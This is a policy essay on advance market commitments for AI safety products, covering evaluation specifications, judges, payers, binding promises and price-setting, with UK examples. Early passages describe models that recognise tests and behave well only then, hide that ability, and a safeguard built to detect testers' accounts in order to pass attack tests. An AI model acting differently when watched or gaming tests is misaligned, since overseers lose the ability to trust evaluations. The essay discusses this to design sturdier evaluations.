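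Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, describes how an outside tester, Apollo, ran into this problem. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in early versions, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. Under an AMC, this testing would not have given the supplier a pass or a fail.

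Larger tests do not correct the error that arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The judge will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. A test ten times as long will give a more precise estimate, but it will still be centred on 0.1%.

A specification based on observed behaviour can therefore reward the wrong product even if no supplier cheats. An interpretability tool that forecasts good behaviour would score well, because the model behaves well while the judge is checking the forecasts. A supplier of a training method might try ten versions and submit the one with the best score, which could be the version that produces the model best at recognising tests.

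The judge can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, with private details removed. It can then ask the model to tell the tests from genuine conversations, and treat the test results as unreliable if the model does much better than chance. But a model might hide that ability, and it may have recognised a test even if its written reasoning never mentions one. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, might detect this. That is a reason to want such tools, but a poor basis for judging them, because the judge would already need a working tool to check their findings.

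A behavioural specification can still work for some products. In a robustness test, a detailed answer to a forbidden question is a failure whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. A refusal is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the model may have refused only because it detected the test. For products meant to make a model behave well unprompted, the contract should treat a good score as provisional and make a large part of the payment depend on monitoring in ordinary use.

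### Fixed criteria or expert judgement

A supplier could also deliberately design a product to recognize tests. A safeguard might identify the testers' accounts and block nearly everything they send, while treating ordinary customers normally. It could then pass every attack test in the contract. An expert who discovered this would want to reject the product, but the sponsor would still have to pay if the contract bases payment only on the written criteria.

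People who finance suppliers worry about giving the experts that freedom, and a food competition shows why. In 2020, XPRIZE, which organises large innovation prizes, launched a $15 million contest for substitutes for chicken breast and fish fillet, with $10 million for the top three teams. XPRIZE (2024) announced in October that the finalists "came close" but that the judges had declared no grand prize winner, and added that judges have sole and absolute discretion over whether to declare one.

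Finalists and a judge disagree about whether the teams met the published criteria, and XPRIZE's announcement does not resolve the dispute. Four of the six finalists said in a joint statement, quoted in AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand*, that they had passed every pass/fail criterion and that the rules then gave the prize to the three highest-scoring teams. One judge told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the public guidelines set no minimum score.

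The effect on the contestants matters to a sponsor whoever was right. One contestant said that the team would not have entered if it had known how the contest would be run. Several companies had already left in 2023, after a rule change gave the main sponsor 90 days to decide whether to take part in their investment deals. Contestants also tuned their products to the test to some extent. One said that matching the protein content of meat, as the criteria required, could make the product taste worse, and that teams had diverted money from products they could sell.

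Letting judges reject products that meet the written criteria can raise the price a sponsor has to offer. Suppose a supplier must invest $30 million for an 80% chance of meeting the criteria, and the sponsor pays $50 million for success. The expected payment is $40 million, which leaves an expected profit of $10 million. If investors think the judges will reject one qualifying product in four, the chance of payment falls to 60% and the expected payment falls to $30 million, which only covers the investment. The sponsor would have to offer about $67 million to restore the $10 million expected profit.

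If the judges have discretion over $10 million and written criteria decide the other $40 million, the same fear of rejection lowers the expected payment by only $2 million. The judges can still withhold the $10 million from a product that meets only the letter of the contract, but the sponsor will have paid $40 million for it.

The contract can also limit the grounds for rejecting a qualifying product outright. It might allow rejection only if the product behaves differently in tests than in use, or if the supplier trained it on leaked test material. The judge would have to give written evidence within a set time, and the supplier could appeal to an arbitrator. Money saved by a rejection should stay in the fund for other suppliers, so that the payers gain nothing from the rejection.

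How much judgement is needed depends on the product. Verified software needs almost none, because a computer checks the proof. Written criteria can cover most of what matters in a safeguard, if the judge can still reject one that detects when it is being tested. An interpretability tool needs more judgement, because success with planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Even then, a new sponsor should be cautious about relying on judgement, because suppliers have no past decisions from which to predict how it will use its discretion.

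## Finding the payers and users and making the promise binding

Once a judge has approved a product, someone has to pay for it and someone has to use it. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer does both and gets most of the benefit. The vaccine and carbon removal commitments split these roles in different ways.

| Purchase | Payers | Users | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Donors, Gavi and, through the copayment, the countries themselves | Health services in those countries | Children |
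| Permanent carbon removal | Companies with climate targets | The same companies, which count the tons | Everyone affected by the climate |
| Most AI safety products | Undecided | A few frontier developers | The public, including people who never use AI |

Users have far more power in AI safety than they had in the vaccine scheme. A health ministry could not make its own pneumococcal vaccine, whereas a frontier developer could build its own tool and can refuse outsiders access to its model.

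The user can therefore hold up the supplier, even if the sponsor keeps its promise. Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year to have a tool cover its model, and the sponsor adds a $4 million top-up. The supplier spends $3 million adapting the tool to the model. The developer then threatens not to install the tool unless the supplier quietly hands back $2 million. The supplier agrees, because keeping $3 million is better than getting nothing, but that only covers the adaptation and leaves nothing towards the cost of inventing the tool. The developer has received $1 million more than it paid, so its copayment no longer shows that it wants the tool.

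To prevent this, the sponsor could extend the written agreement that gives the judge access to each developer's models. The developer would also promise to give any approved tool the access it needs and to accept no rebates. It would also agree not to use what it learns about a supplier's tool to build its own version for, say, three years. Some developers will refuse, so the sponsor should find out whether enough will sign before it announces a sum, because without them it has no market to offer.

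### A government buying for its own systems

A government that buys safety products for its own AI systems is both payer and user. If it runs the models itself, it can install those products without a developer's permission. The UK has taken a small step in this direction. According to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026), the company Doubleword won a £2 million contract in December to give the government access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on British computers for 18 months. The government could let a supplier or a judge inspect those models, but it would still need a developer's consent to find out whether a tool also works on a closed model.

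Doubleword's contract is one of the first two under a scheme that will spend up to £180 million on British start-ups and small companies, according to Sovereign AI, the state unit that runs it. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced the scheme's four opening competitions in August 2026. One is for technology to test the security and resilience of AI agents, but neither of the first two contracts is for that. The scheme is partly push funding, because it pays some suppliers in advance to build demonstrators, but it could produce suppliers for a later AMC.

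Taxpayers share the cost, so free riding is a problem only between countries, as it was with vaccines. Public procurement rules generally call for open competition, which suits an AMC better than it suits Frontier's private negotiations. Reserving contracts for domestic companies, as the British scheme does, leaves fewer suppliers in a field already short of them.

A department achieves nothing extra by calling its order an AMC if it would have bought the tool anyway, or if its AI vendor would have supplied equal protection under an ordinary contract. Asking vendors to quote prices with and without the protection would help show how much of that protection the department has to pay for.

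### The UK's commitment to buy AI chips

Britain has already made an AMC for AI chips, though not for AI safety. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it in a November 2025 letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*. The government would spend up to £100 million, "subject to due diligence", on chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark. It hoped this would help British chip companies find their first customers.

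The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the commitment. In June 2026, its *UK AI Hardware Plan* raised the sum to £150 million and promised to award it that summer. The money would buy chips for inference (running trained models) in a new £750 million supercomputer. A further £250 million for specialised chips would follow. DSIT reasoned that start-ups without a credible early customer struggle to get past the prototype stage in a market that a few global suppliers dominate.

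The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a press release issued with the plan, defines an AMC as a binding commitment based on "pre-agreed technical specifications". The only test it gives is that the hardware must outperform the current state of the art. Neither the press release nor the plan gives a number or explains whether the comparison covers speed, cost or energy use. Bidders may have received exact thresholds, but the public cannot tell how demanding they were. "Current" is also ambiguous, because the first chips are due to go live in early 2028, when they will have newer rivals. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) points out that the press release also leaves unclear whether "innovative startups" and "British firms" are separate groups.

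On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister, and his government broke up DSIT. According to the Institute for Government, a research institute, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, while AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new prime minister's office. Liz Kendall, the minister who had launched the hardware plan, left DSIT, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle*. Narayan stayed on as AI minister, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a 29 July notice seeking a site for the supercomputer, still listed the £150 million for chips, with the award expected that summer.

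In December, the companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth a total of £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The government did not say how it had divided the money or when each company would deliver, as EconoTimes notes in *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

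Fractile probably did not need the order to build its chip. A month earlier it had raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). That was more than three times the whole commitment. Investors may have been counting on the commitment, which ministers had announced a year before, and a first public customer may help Fractile find others. The order may have mattered more to the other two winners, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing what each received.

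The government also has a conflict of interest. Its Sovereign AI venture fund had already invested in OLIX and Fractile, so the state gains as a shareholder when it buys from them. The fund also works with a publicly funded laboratory that tests new chips. Nothing suggests these ties distorted the awards, but a losing bidder would have reason to wonder whether they did. A government that makes a safety commitment could avoid the problem by barring its investment funds from owning shares in suppliers until the commitment ends.

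The change of prime minister was a weak test of the promise, because Burnham came from the same party as his predecessor and the minister who had announced the commitment kept his post. Before December, suppliers had a minister's letter and a line in a budget, and a government could probably have dropped the scheme with few legal consequences. Contracts with named companies finally made the promise binding, so the scheme is closer to Frontier's offtakes than to the open offer in the vaccine scheme.

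### A coalition of developers

The companies that train the most capable models could pay for safety products jointly, as Frontier's members do for carbon removal. They would use the products themselves, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

Suppose a tool costs $60 million to develop and would make the industry safer, which would be worth $15 million to each of six developers. If all six pay $10 million, each comes out $5 million ahead. A developer that stays out gains the full $15 million if the other five go ahead, which they might, because each would pay $12 million and still gain $3 million. If two stay out, the remaining four pay $15 million each and gain nothing. Even if the paying developers withhold the tool from a company that has not paid, that company still benefits from fewer accidents in the industry.

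The developers could agree that nobody's promise binds until all six have signed. A developer that stayed out would then stop the project and lose its own $5 million gain. But each developer would also have a veto, which it could use to demand a smaller share of the bill. Requiring only five signatures removes the veto but lets one developer benefit without paying.

Large developers already build some safety products without a subsidy, as Anthropic did with its classifiers and natural language autoencoders. A coalition that paid for the same work would mostly change who paid. It would achieve more by paying for products that no member wants to build alone, such as a large shared stock of test models with planted flaws.

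Competition law limits what rivals can agree on. Companies may not use joint purchasing as cover for sharing their plans or fixing what they sell, and a group that buys most of a product can break the law by forcing down its price. EU guidelines consider joint purchasing unlikely to harm competition if the buyers' combined share is 15% or less in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The leading AI developers would make far more than 15% of the purchases of tools that only they use. An agreement not to release models until they pass a certain test would be riskier still, because it restricts the supply of models, even if it improves safety.

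The developers can reduce the legal risk by letting an independent body write the specification and negotiate with suppliers. They would not share their release plans or costs with one another, and each would stay free to buy elsewhere. They could also ask competition authorities for guidance before signing.

An independent body would also help because the product might embarrass the companies paying for it. Developers writing their own specification could leave out the flaws they least want found. Insurers, large business customers or public officials could sit on the body that writes the specification, with enough votes to prevent this.

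### Philanthropists adding to what developers pay

In the closest match to the vaccine scheme, philanthropists would pay the top-up and developers would pay the copayment. The Center for Global Development expects the AI boom to produce $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. It argues that philanthropists can more easily support inventions whose benefits cross borders, and can make promises that outlast annual budgets and elections. A foundation can help without paying for everything. The Gates Foundation supplied only 3% of the vaccine fund, and governments supplied the rest.

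Donors are less likely than developers to know what developers would have done without a subsidy. Suppose donors pay $4 million for each of ten models that a tool covers, or $40 million in all. If the developers would have paid the full price for five of those models anyway, the donors have bought coverage for only five extra models, at $8 million each. Now suppose a developer responds to the subsidy by closing an internal project that already protected two of those five extra models. Only three models are then better protected than they would have been without the subsidy, at more than $13 million each.

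The donors could pay only for coverage beyond what each developer had before the scheme was announced. This requires honest records of the developer's internal work, which outsiders rarely see. The donors could also exclude developers that have large safety teams of their own. But those developers train many of the most capable models, so the subsidy would not reach the models in which a flaw could do the most harm.

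Donors face a conflict of interest too, because much of the expected money comes from shares in AI companies. A donor who owns part of a developer and subsidises its safety spending gets some of the gift back through the value of the shares. OpenAI's foundation would be in this position if it subsidised purchases by OpenAI. US law restricts dealings between private foundations and their major donors, so some gifts may need legal advice. It would be safer for donors to give the money irrevocably to a fund whose board they do not control.

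Donors can free ride too, since each may wait for another to go first. To counter this, a donor can make its pledge conditional on others matching it by a set date. People may ask why some of the world's richest companies need charity to buy a $5 million tool. Donors can reply that they are paying for the public benefit, which the developer would otherwise ignore. A law could instead make the developer pay for that benefit.

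### Could audit rules create lasting demand?

Once the top-up ends, suppliers need another source of demand. Gavi was that source for vaccines, and Frontier hopes public policy will be for carbon removal. In AI safety, the most likely source of lasting demand is a rule requiring developers to pass an outside audit.

Such a rule would create demand for auditors, but for tools only if auditors needed them. An auditor who can satisfy the rule by reading company documents has no reason to pay for an interpretability tool. A rule that required auditors to find a certain share of planted flaws would make a good tool worth buying.

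Lawmakers could also require developers to use the best methods available. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, although the developers may do this themselves. If an AMC led to a better tool, a rule like this could oblige developers to use it or something as good. Developers would expect this, and some might refuse to help test a tool they would later have to buy.

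If developers choose their own auditors, demand for audits will not become demand for good ones. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A sponsor could try the same arrangement with AI auditors, paying them from its fund, before any law required it.

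Governments have so far held back from requiring outside audits of AI models. Six companies' pledges to the White House about hiring auditors are voluntary. EconoTimes reports that Britain's business secretary has rejected mandatory outside testing of models before release. A supplier cannot raise money based on a law that may never pass. Until such a law passes, a sponsor has to promise enough purchases to repay the supplier on their own.

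### What makes a promise credible

The vaccine scheme opened only after the donors had signed legal agreements fixing what each owed. Several donors were to pay in instalments over many years. The World Bank promised to cover late or missed payments from its own funds, in return for a small yearly premium. A vaccine company deciding whether to build a factory could therefore rely on the Bank's credit rather than on future Italian or Russian budgets.

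A single government finds it harder to bind itself. The US Antideficiency Act bars officials from promising money that Congress has not yet appropriated, and Congress usually appropriates for one year at a time. An agency that wanted to offer $500 million for a tool due in 2031 would need Congress to set the money aside now and keep it available until then. Congress would have to fit the whole sum into the current budget, even though nobody may ever earn it.

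In one law, Congress appropriated $5.6 billion for Project BioShield, the US biodefence programme, to use over ten years. The money went into what became the programme's special reserve fund, so companies could see that it existed. But later Congresses took back or diverted more than $2 billion, partly to pay for research, and when the ten years ended in 2013, the programme went back to yearly funding. A signed contract protects suppliers better than an appropriation does, because Congress can undo an appropriation by passing another law, while a court can make the government pay damages for breaking a contract.

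BioShield's first large contract failed for a different reason. In 2004 VaxGen, a small Californian company, agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, with payment on delivery. It ran into technical problems, missed a deadline to start a clinical trial and lost the contract in 2006. The government had paid little, as intended, but had no vaccine. Congress responded that year by letting officials pay part of the price when suppliers reached agreed milestones. A binding promise was not enough for a small company that needed cash during development, and many suppliers of AI safety products would also be small.

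Most US government contracts also allow the government to cancel "for convenience". If it does, it pays the supplier's costs to date and a reasonable profit on completed work, but not the profit the supplier expected from the rest of the contract. An official can use this right to press for a lower price. Under an AMC, the government would have to give up the right, or at least agree to pay a fee for using it.

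The Center for Global Development proposes a permanent "AMC bank" so that each sponsor doesn't have to solve these problems again. The bank would hold the money, standardise the contracts, arrange independent checks and pay the suppliers. Many possible AMCs are too small to justify their own trust fund, or fall outside a development bank's mandate, as one for AI safety probably would.

The centre lists schemes that are ready for funders and worth $10 billion to $12 billion in total. They range from about $12 million for sensors that test drinking water to several billion for a universal Covid-19 vaccine, and none is for AI safety. The proposal comes from the director of a group that designs such schemes, who has an interest in seeing more of them. It does not settle who would host the bank.

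A sponsor can put the full sum into an escrow account at the start and instruct a trustee to pay whenever the judge certifies a delivery. The sponsor then cannot spend the money on anything else for years, which is the main drawback of the arrangement and also why suppliers would believe the promise.

### Changing the terms without breaking the promise

The more firmly a sponsor binds itself, the longer it may have to pay for something that is out of date. If a sponsor promised never to tighten its specification for an interpretability tool, as the vaccine sponsors did with their vaccine specification, it might still be paying for the tool after developers had moved on to models that the tool didn't work on. But if the sponsor can change the terms whenever it likes, suppliers have no reason to trust those terms.

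A contract can allow changes while limiting what they cost a supplier that has already invested. With illustrative figures, the clauses might read as follows:

1. The sponsor reviews the specification once a year, on a fixed date, and publishes any change six months before it takes effect.
2. A change applies only to suppliers that register after it takes effect. Earlier suppliers may keep the old terms for three years or switch to the new ones.
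3. The offer closes to new suppliers after five years and ends after eight. A supplier that has passed the judge's midway check gets one more year to finish.
4. The sponsor may withdraw the offer early for a whole class of product, but not for a single supplier. It must then pay a break fee, from a published schedule, to every registered supplier that has passed the midway check.

The second clause gives companies a reason to register early just to lock in easier terms. To discourage this, the sponsor could require proof that an applicant has already spent, say, $2 million on the product. The clause also disadvantages newcomers, who may have to meet a higher standard than an older rival for the same top-up. This follows from protecting the supplier that invested first, and the three-year limit makes it temporary. The fourth clause covers whole classes of product because a sponsor that could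 drop a single supplier could also threaten to do so, which would recreate the hold-up problem.

The break fee has to be large enough that a supplier expects a profit despite the risk that the sponsor withdraws. Suppose a supplier plans to spend $10 million a year for three years for a 60% chance of winning $70 million. Its expected payment is $42 million and its cost is $30 million, so it expects a $12 million profit. After two years, the field may have changed and the sponsor may want to withdraw. If the sponsor can withdraw without paying a fee, the supplier loses the $20 million it has spent. A supplier that thinks there is a 50% chance of this expects to lose $4 million, so it won't start. With a $20 million break fee, it expects to gain $6 million and goes ahead.

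A fee that only repays the supplier's costs still lets the sponsor withdraw too easily. By paying a $20 million fee, the sponsor avoids an expected payment of $42 million, so it gains by withdrawing whenever it values the supplier's chance of success at less than $22 million. But the supplier needs only another $10 million to finish the work. If the chance of success is worth $15 million, the sponsor would withdraw even though the work is worth finishing. A fee of $32 million, the expected payment minus the remaining cost, corrects this. The sponsor then withdraws only if the chance of success is worth less than $10 million, and the supplier expects the same $12 million profit whether or not the sponsor withdraws.

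A real sponsor will not know the supplier's costs or its chance of success, so any schedule of fees will be partly a guess. A supplier whose work is going badly would welcome a withdrawal, so only suppliers that have passed the midway check should receive a fee. The sponsor must also put the money for these fees in escrow at the start. If 20 suppliers qualified for $20 million each, withdrawing would cost $400 million, so the sponsor would need to cap either the number of registered suppliers or the total it could owe them.

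## Setting the price, the quantity and the payment terms

A binding promise achieves nothing if the price is too low for anyone to start work. The supplier has to spend money on development before it knows whether its product will pass the judge's tests. It will go ahead only if

p × N × (P − c) ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ ≥ D

Economists call this the participation condition. Here p is the probability of success, N is the number of units the sponsor will buy, P is the price per unit, and c is the cost of supplying each unit. D is the development cost, which the supplier spends at the start. T is the number of years until the revenue arrives, and r is the yearly return that investors require.

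In an invented example, a company wants to develop a service that audits AI models for hidden flaws. Development costs $60 million and has a 30% chance of success. If it succeeds, the sponsor will buy 200 audits, each of which costs the company $0.5 million to carry out, and all the revenue arrives after three years. Investors require a return of 20% a year, so the $60 million they put in today must bring back $104 million on average. With a 30% chance of success, the company must therefore earn $346 million above the cost of the audits if it succeeds, or $1.73 million per audit. Adding the $0.5 million cost of each audit gives a minimum price of about $2.23 million, so the sponsor needs a fund of about $446 million.

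The $446 million fund is more than seven times the $60 million development cost because it also includes $100 million to carry out the audits, $44 million for investors' three-year wait, and $242 million for the risk of failure. Once a supplier has succeeded, critics may notice only the audit and development costs and find the fund extravagant.

The price depends heavily on the chance of success, which neither side knows well. The lowest workable price is $3.96 million if the chance is 15%, and $1.36 million if it is 60%. Timing also affects the price, which rises to $2.73 million if the sponsor buys 50 audits a year in years three to six. The fund then rises to $545 million. A sponsor should also ask whether an investor's required return already allows for failed projects. Venture investors often quote a high target that does, so combining it with a 30% chance of success would count the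 same risk twice.

### One supplier or several

If the sponsor promises two suppliers 100 audits each, each supplier has to recover its development cost from half as many sales. The lowest workable price rises to about $3.96 million per audit, and the fund rises to $791 million. If only one supplier succeeds, half the fund goes unspent.

The sponsor can do better by letting a lone successful supplier carry out all 200 audits, and splitting the order only if more than one succeeds. Each supplier then expects more work and will accept a lower price. If the suppliers' chances are independent, the figures are:

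| Suppliers that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Lowest workable price | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $2.23 million | $446 million |
| 2 | 51% | $2.53 million | $507 million |
| 3 | 66% | $2.87 million | $573 million |
| 5 | 83% | $3.62 million | $723 million |

Companies that rely on the same technique tend to fail together, so adding another may barely raise the chance of success. If two suppliers always succeed or fail together, the price is $3.96 million again, and the chance of getting any audits is still 30%.

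The Market Shaping Accelerator, a group that designs pull funding, has published a calculator for setting the size of the payment. According to the Center for Global Development, the user enters the cost of each attempt, its chance of success and the overall chance of success the sponsor wants. The calculator then estimates how many attempts the sponsor needs to attract and how large a payment that will take. The estimate is meant only to be the right order of magnitude. Sponsors have often based the payment on the revenue of similar products instead, as in the 2005 malaria proposal, but independent AI audits have little revenue history to use.

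Attracting several suppliers also protects the sponsor if one stops work, and can hold down prices later. Kremer and colleagues note that *Strong Medicine* gave priority to getting a first vaccine. It relied on a price cap to keep that vaccine cheap. Contracts could also penalize interrupted supply. The pneumococcal sponsors wanted several suppliers and reserved some of the money for later entrants. For a distant target, such a reserve weakens the incentive to be first. In the audit example, reserving 50 of the 200 audits for later entrants raises the lowest price per audit that the first supplier would accept from $2.23 million to $2.80 million. If later entrants receive the same price, the fund grows by $115 million. A sponsor could instead leave out the reserve and later offer a separate AMC for a better product.

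Arnesen and Glennerster write in *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change* that one advantage of pull funding over patents is that no single firm ends up with a monopoly over the invention. A sponsor that relies on one supplier loses some of that advantage and needs a firm cap on the price after the subsidy ends.

### Who should wait for the money

Suppose a $30 million grant covers half of the development cost. A single supplier then needs only $1.36 million per audit, or $273 million in all. Including the grant, the most the sponsor can spend falls from $446 million to $303 million.

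A $30 million grant today reduces the payment for success by $173 million, but the sponsor loses the grant if the supplier fails, and would have owed that $173 million only 30% of the time. The expected saving is therefore $52 million in three years, a return of 20% a year on the grant. A sponsor whose money would earn less than that elsewhere does better by giving the grant.

Delaney argues that AI philanthropists may prefer to pay later because their investments could grow very quickly, perhaps more than doubling what each dollar buys. A reader replied that paying later helps only if the funder expects a higher return than the supplier does. The reader is right in the audit example, where the two options cost the same when both sides can earn 20%. During an AI boom, the supplier's investors may have the same opportunities as the donors. If those investors require 40% a year, the lowest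 workable price rises to $3.24 million and the fund to $649 million. If they could double their money every year, the fund would have to be $1.7 billion.

Grants have other drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. A company that privately knows its method is hopeless will still accept $30 million, and a sponsor that promises to pay half the development cost has to find out what that cost is. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) finds that sharing development costs helps most with drugs that are expensive to develop and barely changes the incentive for those that are cheap to develop. An AMC can strengthen the incentive for every kind of drug, and the government doesn't need to observe the firm's costs.

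A sponsor can limit its losses by paying the grant in stages. It might release $5 million at the start, $10 million after a working prototype and $15 million after a trial with a developer. If the project never produces a working prototype, the sponsor loses only $5 million.

Even a supplier that meets the participation condition may be unable to raise the money. Prepurchases would help such a supplier, as they helped Frontier's. For example, the sponsor could pay in advance for five early audits at $1 million each. The supplier would gain some cash and a first customer, and the sponsor would learn how a developer responds to the results. The sum is too small to replace outside investment, so the supplier would still have to persuade investors that its method might work.

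### Copayments, tail prices and upkeep

If AI developers pay the $0.5 million running cost of each audit as a copayment, the sponsor's top-up is $1.73 million and its fund shrinks to $346 million. Developers then have a reason to turn down audits they think are worth less than the running cost.

For vaccines, Kremer and colleagues recommend a copayment below the cost of production. They also suggest treating a new vaccine like a free sample, since governments are slow to adopt unfamiliar products. An audit sponsor could make each developer's first audit free and charge $0.5 million for later ones. Even if the sponsor doesn't need the money, it can use the charge to test whether developers still find the audits useful. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a good malaria vaccine that is no longer needed when it arrives, because genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry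 the disease. Similarly, a developer might stop paying for audits that look for a flaw its newer models no longer have.

Developers will still need audits after the top-up ends, so the contract should include a tail price. Suppose the sponsor pays $3.96 million for each of the first 100 audits and a tail price of $0.5 million for each of the next 100. The total is still $446 million, because the first 100 audits now bring in the whole $346 million the supplier needs on top of its running costs. At 50 audits a year, the supplier can recover its investment sooner, and the fund can fall from $545 million to $477 million.

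The tail price should leave the supplier a small profit, because a price that only covers costs gives it little reason to do the work well. Costs may also rise, since larger models can take more computing to audit. If an audit cost $0.8 million, a supplier bound to charge $0.5 million would lose money on each one and be tempted to audit less thoroughly.

The supplier also has to keep the tool up to date. If that costs $5 million a year for four years, adding $0.1 million to the price of each audit would cover it, but only if developers order all 200 audits. A separate yearly fee is safer for the supplier, and the sponsor can stop paying it if the tool fails a retest.

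For audits, capacity means trained staff and computing power, which a supplier can add gradually. Gros and Gros (2021), in *Incentives for accelerating the production of Covid-19 vaccines*, studied contracts that fixed only the total quantity due over a period. Building capacity quickly is expensive, so these contracts gave firms no incentive to hurry, even at a higher price. A price that varies steadily with the delivery date would align the firm's interest with society's.

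An audit sponsor could pay $2.98 million for each audit delivered in year three and $0.2 million less in each later year. With 50 audits a year, this would still cover the supplier's costs and required return. The contract should not count time lost when a developer delays access to its model, because the supplier cannot control such delays.

### When research gets cheaper after the price is set

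Suppliers can use AI to develop AI safety products, which may change their costs during the contract. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the November 2026 update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. At that original rate, the length would double nine times in three years, an increase of about 500 times. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a sponsor that fixes a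 price for three years is making an assumption about it.

Costs may not fall as fast as task length grows. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. It may therefore become cheap to write an auditor's software well before it becomes cheap to decide what the auditor should look for.

Direct evidence on the speed of research is harder to use. Newsroom America reports that an earlier METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a sponsor cannot use it to forecast what an audit tool will cost to develop.

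A sponsor could measure changes in cost for itself. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. Below it, AI is cheaper. In a contest to train a small language model faster, the horizon was between $0 and $3,300, but METR tested only older models, which are much weaker than those released since. A sponsor could repeat the comparison every year on audit tasks.

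If AI cuts the running cost of an audit from $0.5 million to $0.1 million after the sponsor has fixed the price, the supplier gains $80 million. If AI instead cuts the development cost from $60 million to $20 million before the supplier has spent it, the lowest workable price falls to $1.08 million per audit. A sponsor that had already promised $2.23 million per audit would overpay by $230 million in total.

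Another risk is that no company starts because each expects research to get cheaper. A company that begins today spends $60 million, while a rival that waits two years might spend $20 million and finish at about the same time. Raising the price for everyone doesn't solve this, because late starters would get the higher price too. Reserving the first 100 audits for whichever supplier passes first gives companies a better reason to start early. If a company could start late, spend less and still pass first, the sponsor might also do better to wait, unless the product is urgent.

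### Fixed prices, indexed prices and auctions

With a fixed price, the supplier keeps everything it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs. It can also show investors exactly what it will earn if it succeeds. The sponsor bears the risk of overpaying, which is easier to accept when the contract is short.

An indexed price rises and falls with an outside measure, such as the price of computing or the pay of security engineers. The pneumococcal designers considered adjusting for inflation, but a safety sponsor may need to adjust for falling costs. The sponsor should index only the part of the price that covers future work. In the audit example, $1.73 million repays development and $0.5 million covers running costs. If the index falls by 60%, the price drops to $1.93 million and the sponsor saves $60 million on 200 audits. Indexing the other $1.73 million would take back money the supplier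 needs to repay an investment it has already made. The index must not depend on the supplier's own spending, or the supplier will have no reason to spend less.

Prices set by repeated auctions follow costs most closely. The sponsor could buy 50 audits each year from the cheapest approved supplier. But once two suppliers have finished development, each would rather accept slightly more than $0.5 million than lose the order. Competition could push the price down to that level, and then neither would recover the $60 million it spent on development. Companies that foresee this will not invest, so auctions alone can recreate the hold-up problem that the AMC is meant to solve.

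A mix of these methods suits audits better than any one alone. The sponsor could fix the price of the first 100 audits at a level that repays development, with an index for running costs. It could then auction later audits each year, with a maximum price. If AI makes audits much cheaper, the sponsor will pay less for the later ones while still keeping its promise to the company that invested first.

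The sponsor still has to choose the first price without knowing suppliers' costs. If there are enough companies to compete, it could ask them to bid for the commitment before they invest. With only one likely supplier, it could offer a choice of contracts. Kremer and colleagues worked out the best contracts to offer when the sponsor knows only that a firm's production cost is either high or low. A firm that reports a low cost gets a contract for the full efficient quantity. When the firm's bargaining power is weak, the contract for a firm that reports a high cost covers less than the efficient quantity, so that a low-cost firm gains nothing by claiming its cost is high. The low-cost firm still earns more than it needs. Paying it less would mean buying even less if costs turned out to be high, though critics may call the extra profit a giveaway once the firm's costs become known.

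### What the product is worth

The participation condition sets the lowest price a supplier will accept. The buyer's benefit, which includes the benefit to the public because the sponsor pays on the public's behalf, sets the highest price worth paying. If the lowest price is above the highest, the sponsor should not offer the AMC. The sponsor pays nothing if the supplier fails, so it can compare the price with the value of a delivered product without allowing for the chance of failure.

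Vaccine designers estimate this value before they set a price. *Quantifying the Social Value of a Universal COVID-19 Vaccine* (Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a vaccine against all variants would be worth $1.5 trillion to $2.6 trillion more to the United States than boosters for each variant. This is the right comparison for a sponsor because people would otherwise use those boosters.

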